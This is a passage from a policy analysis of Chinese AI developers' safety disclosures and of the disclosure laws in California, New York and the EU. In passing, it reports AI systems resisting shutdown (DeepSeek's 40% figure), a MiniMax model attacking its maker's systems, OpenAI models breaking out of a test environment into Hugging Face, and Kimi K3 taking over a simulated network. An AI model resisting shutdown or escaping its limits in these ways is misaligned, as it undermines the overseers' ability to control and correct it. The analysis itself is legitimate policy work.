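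An American rival that had not yet tried its models on encryption could still learn from MiniMax's statement that such results were possible, whereas the usual complaint is that disclosure helps Chinese developers learn from American ones. The third premise of the case against disclosure, that rivals publish nothing comparable, was already weak for technical methods. MiniMax's statement weakens it for dangerous capabilities too, but only slightly, because the company released so little detail.

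MiniMax also published a good deal about how it built the model. In its launch post, MiniMax describes a new attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates pieces of text to one another) that reduces the need for scarce memory chips. It reports spending the equivalent of 20% of its pretraining compute on reinforcement learning. American developers could use either fact more readily than any safety result.

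The same post lists "RSI", presumably recursive self-improvement, among the tasks at which M4 leads Chinese and open models, but DeepSeek's policy treats self-improvement as part of the risk of losing control. The two companies evidently did not agree on which abilities to advertise and which to treat as risks.

Ma also writes that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly introduced restrictions to curb misuse, but gives no details. Moonshot's are the best documented. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports that in October, when the company announced the cuts to K3.1 Pro's cyber training, it also argued that open weights help more organizations inspect their own software, including neglected old systems. Without details, the reported measures at Alibaba and Tencent are weak evidence of anything beyond a general trend.

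### Whether the American example was the cause

American companies had been publishing safety frameworks since September 2023, when Anthropic issued its first, so DeepSeek's policy came more than three years after the American example began. At least six explanations could account for what DeepSeek and the other companies did, and they lead one to expect different things:

| Possible cause | Expected timing | Expected wording and content |
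|---|---|---|
| American example | Soon after American companies publish | American thresholds, tests and citations |
| EU law | Around August 2026, when enforcement began | European terms and risk categories |
| Chinese regulation | Soon after new rules or official warnings | Internal approvals, records and limits on exports |
| Investors | Around fundraising | Reassurance about legal and commercial risks |
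| Rising capability | When the company's own model becomes dangerous | Limits on the ability that caused alarm |
| Chinese safety researchers | After they publish frameworks and tests | Their red lines and risk categories |

The only direct citation reported from DeepSeek's policy, to the framework by Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory, supports the last explanation. The policy's four risks are Concordia's five with biology and chemistry combined. The policy appeared a week after Concordia's assessment, which is too soon for it to have been written in response, so DeepSeek had probably planned the policy and the assessment together.

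The wording shows European influence. "Systemic risk" is EU law's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice names almost the same four groups of risk, including one called "harmful manipulation". But Concordia uses the same vocabulary, and in 2026 the European AI Office chose Concordia as one of 20 organizations for a workshop on standards for outside evaluators. DeepSeek could have taken the terms from Concordia without much concern for European law.

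DeepSeek had also been under pressure from foreign regulators. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes a wave of scrutiny after R1, including from data protection authorities. That pressure would more naturally lead to disclosures about personal data than to tests of whether a model resists shutdown. It also began nearly two years before the policy, so it can't by itself explain why DeepSeek acted in December 2026.

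#### Pressure from the Chinese government

Chinese regulation explains the timing better. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. China issued new national guidance on extreme AI risks in September and draft export controls on AI tools for hacking in October. The draft cited possible attacks on infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. A developer that wanted to keep releasing weights had good reason to show that it could decide responsibly which ones to withhold.

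The design of DeepSeek's committee also seems to draw on Chinese rules. China's trial rules on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, call for committees of at least seven members with one chair. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and nearly the same name.

Courts may have added an incentive to keep records. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court under which a provider of AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A company sued under this rule would want written evidence of its precautions, and DeepSeek's policy requires traceable internal records before the company releases an L3 model. This could explain why DeepSeek documents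 its analysis without promising to publish it.

Regulation is a weaker explanation for the decision to publish, since DeepSeek could have satisfied its own government in private, as Chinese companies usually do. It may have wanted to reassure foreign customers or influence the rules that Beijing was still drafting. Earlier Chinese industry pledges became the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, according to Singer, so a company that writes a policy early might have some influence over the law that follows.

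#### Investors and more capable models

The timing is also consistent with fundraising. On November 19, a Yicai headline said that 31 investors had emerged in a possible DeepSeek funding round of about 100 billion, presumably in yuan. Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore nonprofit on AI governance, told Digitimes that American developers publish risk reports partly to support their fundraising. But Digitimes also reports that experts think Chinese companies keep risk findings quiet to protect market confidence. Investors could therefore push a company toward disclosure or away from it. They could also get the information privately, and would probably prefer to learn about the 40% shutdown figure that way.

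Rising capability is the most natural explanation for what Moonshot and MiniMax did. Both limited hacking, the ability that had advanced most visibly, and MiniMax acted after its model attacked the company's own systems. Rising capability is a weaker explanation for what DeepSeek did, because its V4 Pro was behind in every area Concordia tested. DeepSeek might have had a stronger model in development, but the evidence made public in November suggested that it had less to fear from its own models than its competitors had from theirs.

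#### What came from the United States

American influence is clearest in the tests. Concordia mentions a benchmark called Agentic-Misalignment, the name of a published Anthropic experiment. Its assessment also includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a comparison, and DeepSeek's highest tier depends on the leading closed models. Shared tests are among the things one would expect to see if Chinese practice were following American practice. As with R1, they help a rival check its model more than they help it build a stronger one.

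There is less evidence that American companies persuaded DeepSeek to adopt a policy or publish it. Neither 刘 nor TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the policy cites an American framework. 刘 compares the policy with OpenAI's November account of its own risk management and with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to limit how fast AI can improve itself, but the comparison is the reporter's own. The lack of a reported citation is only weak evidence against American influence, given the Chinese preference for ideas with domestic roots.

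*Global Times* also had little interest in crediting the United States. Ma quotes Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who calls the new restrictions "self-initiated" and a sign of Chinese companies' responsibility. Liu accuses some American critics of using safety as a tool of rivalry. A company that presented its policy as an imitation of Anthropic's would undermine this account.

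The United States may have influenced Chinese developers more by alarming Beijing than by setting an example. According to The Straits Times, concern about American models such as Mythos strengthened Beijing's efforts to control its own. Chinese officials knew what Mythos could do largely because Anthropic and its testers had published their test results. If those results led to the July meetings, and the meetings encouraged companies to write release policies, then American disclosure changed Chinese behaviour without any Chinese company deciding to copy an American norm.

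The seventh premise, that Chinese developers adopt disclosure practices partly because American developers do, therefore has some support, mostly from the testing methods. Much of the influence seems to have passed through Chinese researchers who follow American and European work closely. If American companies had published nothing, DeepSeek would probably still have needed some policy, because its government and its own researchers would have wanted one. But the tests behind it would have been cruder, and the boundary of L3 would have been harder to find.

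The eighth premise, that Chinese companies would publish later or less fully if the Americans stopped, remains largely untested, because the leading American companies kept publishing throughout 2026.

The ninth premise, that Chinese disclosures are informative enough to matter, has gained more support. Concordia's assessment includes results and methods, and DeepSeek's policy includes a threshold that could stop a release, but neither document has all three. The assessment also came too late to inform the release it concerned. The required statement in DeepSeek's next model card could provide all three at launch if it includes test scores, but the company could also meet its own rule with a paragraph that lists four risks and records the committee's approval.

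## Disclosure laws in California and the European Union

Since January 2026, California has required some safety disclosure under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Critics of one-sided disclosure mostly treat it as voluntary for American companies. The European Union's AI Act also covers developers from other countries, including China, that offer their models in Europe.

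### What California makes companies publish

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later stages such as reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

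| What the developer must produce | Who must do it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review; major changes within 30 days, with reasons |
| Basic facts, such as languages and intended uses | All frontier developers | The public | By the time of deployment |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | The public | By the time of deployment |
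| Summary of risks from using models internally | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The same office | Within 15 days |

A system card that contains the required information counts as the public report. For a smaller developer, the report is close to the short fact sheet that Perault proposed.

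The law does not prescribe tests or require companies to report scores, and it lets them set their own thresholds. It defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A company could therefore leave out of its disclosures much of what its model can do for a hacker who supervises it.

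A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Releasing open weights counts as deployment. The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview presumably counted too, because Anthropic's partners used the model to secure their own software. If the model was above the computing threshold, Anthropic had to publish some account of the model's catastrophic risks. Anthropic published about 245 pages, though a few would probably have been enough to meet the requirement.

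Companies may redact what they must to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

These exceptions cover most of what critics of disclosure worry about. For example, a company could remove an elicitation method as a trade secret, or details of an unfixed software flaw to protect public safety. A rival might still learn something from the notice of a redaction, since a company that removes a cyber result for national security reasons probably got an impressive result, but the company can keep the notice vague. The greater danger may be that companies remove too much, because the law requires no routine check on whether redactions are necessary.

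SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban makes a system card more believable to the public and to a rival deciding whether an American company is as far ahead as it claims.

### Whether the law could reach a Chinese developer

SB 53's definitions are not limited to American companies, and the law does not specify where a model must be trained. A Chinese company that offers a large enough model to Californians could plausibly fall under it.

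A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of parameters the model uses at a time × the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion such parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model it built R1 on. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of California's threshold. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, over eleven times V3's total.

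Newer Chinese models may be closer to the compute threshold, but outsiders often can't check. For example, Moonshot has not disclosed the size of Kimi K3's training data. The revenue threshold is easier to judge. Alibaba and Tencent are far above it, but start-ups such as Moonshot may be below it, in which case they would have to publish only the basic facts.

SB 53 would be difficult to enforce even against a company it clearly covered. Only California's attorney general can sue, and only large frontier developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general would have to convince a court that it had jurisdiction, then collect the penalty from a company that might own nothing in the United States. The law gives the state no power to block a model. American companies that host Chinese models don't have to report on them, because the law's duties apply to whoever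 trained the model.

### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, so New York might eventually require more than California does. The act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. It would therefore seem to cover a sufficiently large Chinese model running in a New York data center.

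No federal law had replaced the state rules by early December 2026. President Trump had issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes, but an order cannot repeal a state's statute. SB 53 does give way wherever federal law pre-empts it, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would do this:

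- In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- In September, a Senate draft proposed overriding them while giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.

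In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the November elections, but they think a federal standard is now possible.

If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing its own publication requirement, some American companies might publish less. That would allow the first real test of the eighth premise, that Chinese developers would publish later or less fully if American companies stopped publishing.

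### What the EU requires

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer then has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, but can argue that its model is an exception, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would reach the EU's threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, only slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. The EU's rules therefore probably cover many more Chinese models than California's do. V3 itself used about a third of the computing power needed to reach the threshold. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, questions whether the European Commission will keep relying mainly on computing power, given DeepSeek's apparent efficiency.

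Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. CSIS's *DeepSeek*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, says open-source developers are exempt from some documentation requirements, but not from these duties, which apply above the computing threshold. Models on the European market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). That group includes R1, but not GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro.

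The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, even if the model is open, but it does not require them to publish a safety report. A rival might find the training summary more useful than a summary of risks, though it describes the data sources only broadly and does not include the data itself.

#### The Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply with EU law by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission, the code has a separate chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. Signatories give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each new model, including its risk assessment, safeguards and the reasons for releasing it.

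The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already completed the process.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral have signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026. Companies outside the Code must still obey the EU AI Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate compliance by other means.

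Chinese model developers also did not join an EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organizations had joined by August. Zhang Ying (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, a commentary for Internet Law Review, argues that signing EU codes could help these developers win European customers but might provoke Chinese limits on sending advanced model weights abroad. The European market is valuable to them. Siemens, for example, is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software.

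### How the EU has used its powers

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it.

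A European Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall of an open-weight model could stop official distribution in Europe but couldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is unclear whether any went to Chinese companies. The clearest reported step towards a Chinese developer was the office's close monitoring of DeepSeek. MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* bases this on an internal document that mentioned government surveillance, military uses and misuse by criminals and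 other malicious actors. No EU fine or restriction against a Chinese developer under these rules appears to have become public by early December.

Publicly visible enforcement has concerned American companies. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents and the changes they had made in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). OpenAI had publicly confirmed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

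His complaint is a good argument for publication, because the post alerted regulators to something they had not learned privately. But it also shows how the law can put open companies at a disadvantage, since a company that admits an incident gives regulators a reason to investigate, while one that says nothing may escape attention. Unless the AI Office looks for problems itself, enforcement could fall hardest on the companies that disclose the most.

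The EU's AI Office has limited capacity to do so. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that only about 40 people work in the office's AI safety unit and that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The November newsletter also describes an open letter to EU leaders, whose signatories warn that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The office could at least test Chinese open-weight models without the developers' help.

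### One test result under each law

In tests by the British and American governments, Kimi K3 fully took over a simulated company network in one of 10 attempts. The table assumes that a developer found the same result before release, treated the test as part of its assessment of catastrophic or systemic risk, and disclosed only what the law required.

| Developer and model | Public under California law | Available to the EU's AI Office | Public under EU rules |
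|---|---|---|---|
| Large American developer that signed the Code | A summary of the assessment and its results | A detailed account of the test and its result | At most a high-level description |
| Large Chinese developer, above 10²⁶ operations, that has not signed | The same summary in principle, if California could enforce it | Evidence that it evaluated the model, with details on request | No test result |
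| Chinese start-up, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations | Nothing | Evidence that it evaluated the model, with details on request | No test result |
| Large American developer that only uses the model internally | Nothing; the state gets a confidential summary | Depends on how the rules apply before release | Nothing |

The American developer that releases the model might comply with California's law by publishing a sentence such as "in tests, the model sometimes took over a small network without human help". The developer would not have to give the success rate of one in 10, describe the network or explain how it prompted the model. From January 2027, the same sentence would probably meet New York's requirements as well. A rival would learn from it that such an attack was possible, but not how to train a model to carry it out.

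Neither law would have told the public as much about K3 as the two governments did.

### Whether compulsory publication helps rivals

SB 53 followed Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a 2024 bill meant to prevent catastrophic harms (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). In the spring of 2025, before SB 53 passed, Google and Villasenor warned that disclosure mandates could help foreign rivals, but both were objecting to broader rules than those California adopted.

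The legislature's findings in SB 53 partly answer the concern that disclosure helps rivals. The legislature noted that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, so rivals could read them anyway. It also claimed that transparency can advance competition, which is awkward for anyone mainly concerned with the American lead, because that could include competition from China. The redaction clause is a stronger answer, since it lets a company withhold a result that would help a rival.

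Redactions don't fully address Ding's argument that compulsory warnings signal a lead and spur rivals on. Even California's short summary could have this effect if it revealed a surprising ability. But a company that must file a report for every new model reveals less by filing one than a company that reports only when it is alarmed. Rivals then learn only from the report's contents, which the company can keep brief.

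Mandatory disclosure also reduces the advantage that American companies such as xAI gain by publishing less than their competitors, because SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish at least a summary. California's legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

The law has done less to even out disclosure between the United States and China. For now, it sets a minimum for American developers but does little to increase what Chinese developers disclose. California requires public summaries, but it can enforce that requirement mainly against American companies. The EU has a better chance of getting information from Chinese developers because it can fine them and restrict their access to a market they want, but most of that information would stay with the AI Office. American developers could not read it, so the third premise, that rivals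 publish nothing comparable, would remain almost as true as before. European regulators would still know more about Chinese models and could use their powers before a dangerous one spread further.
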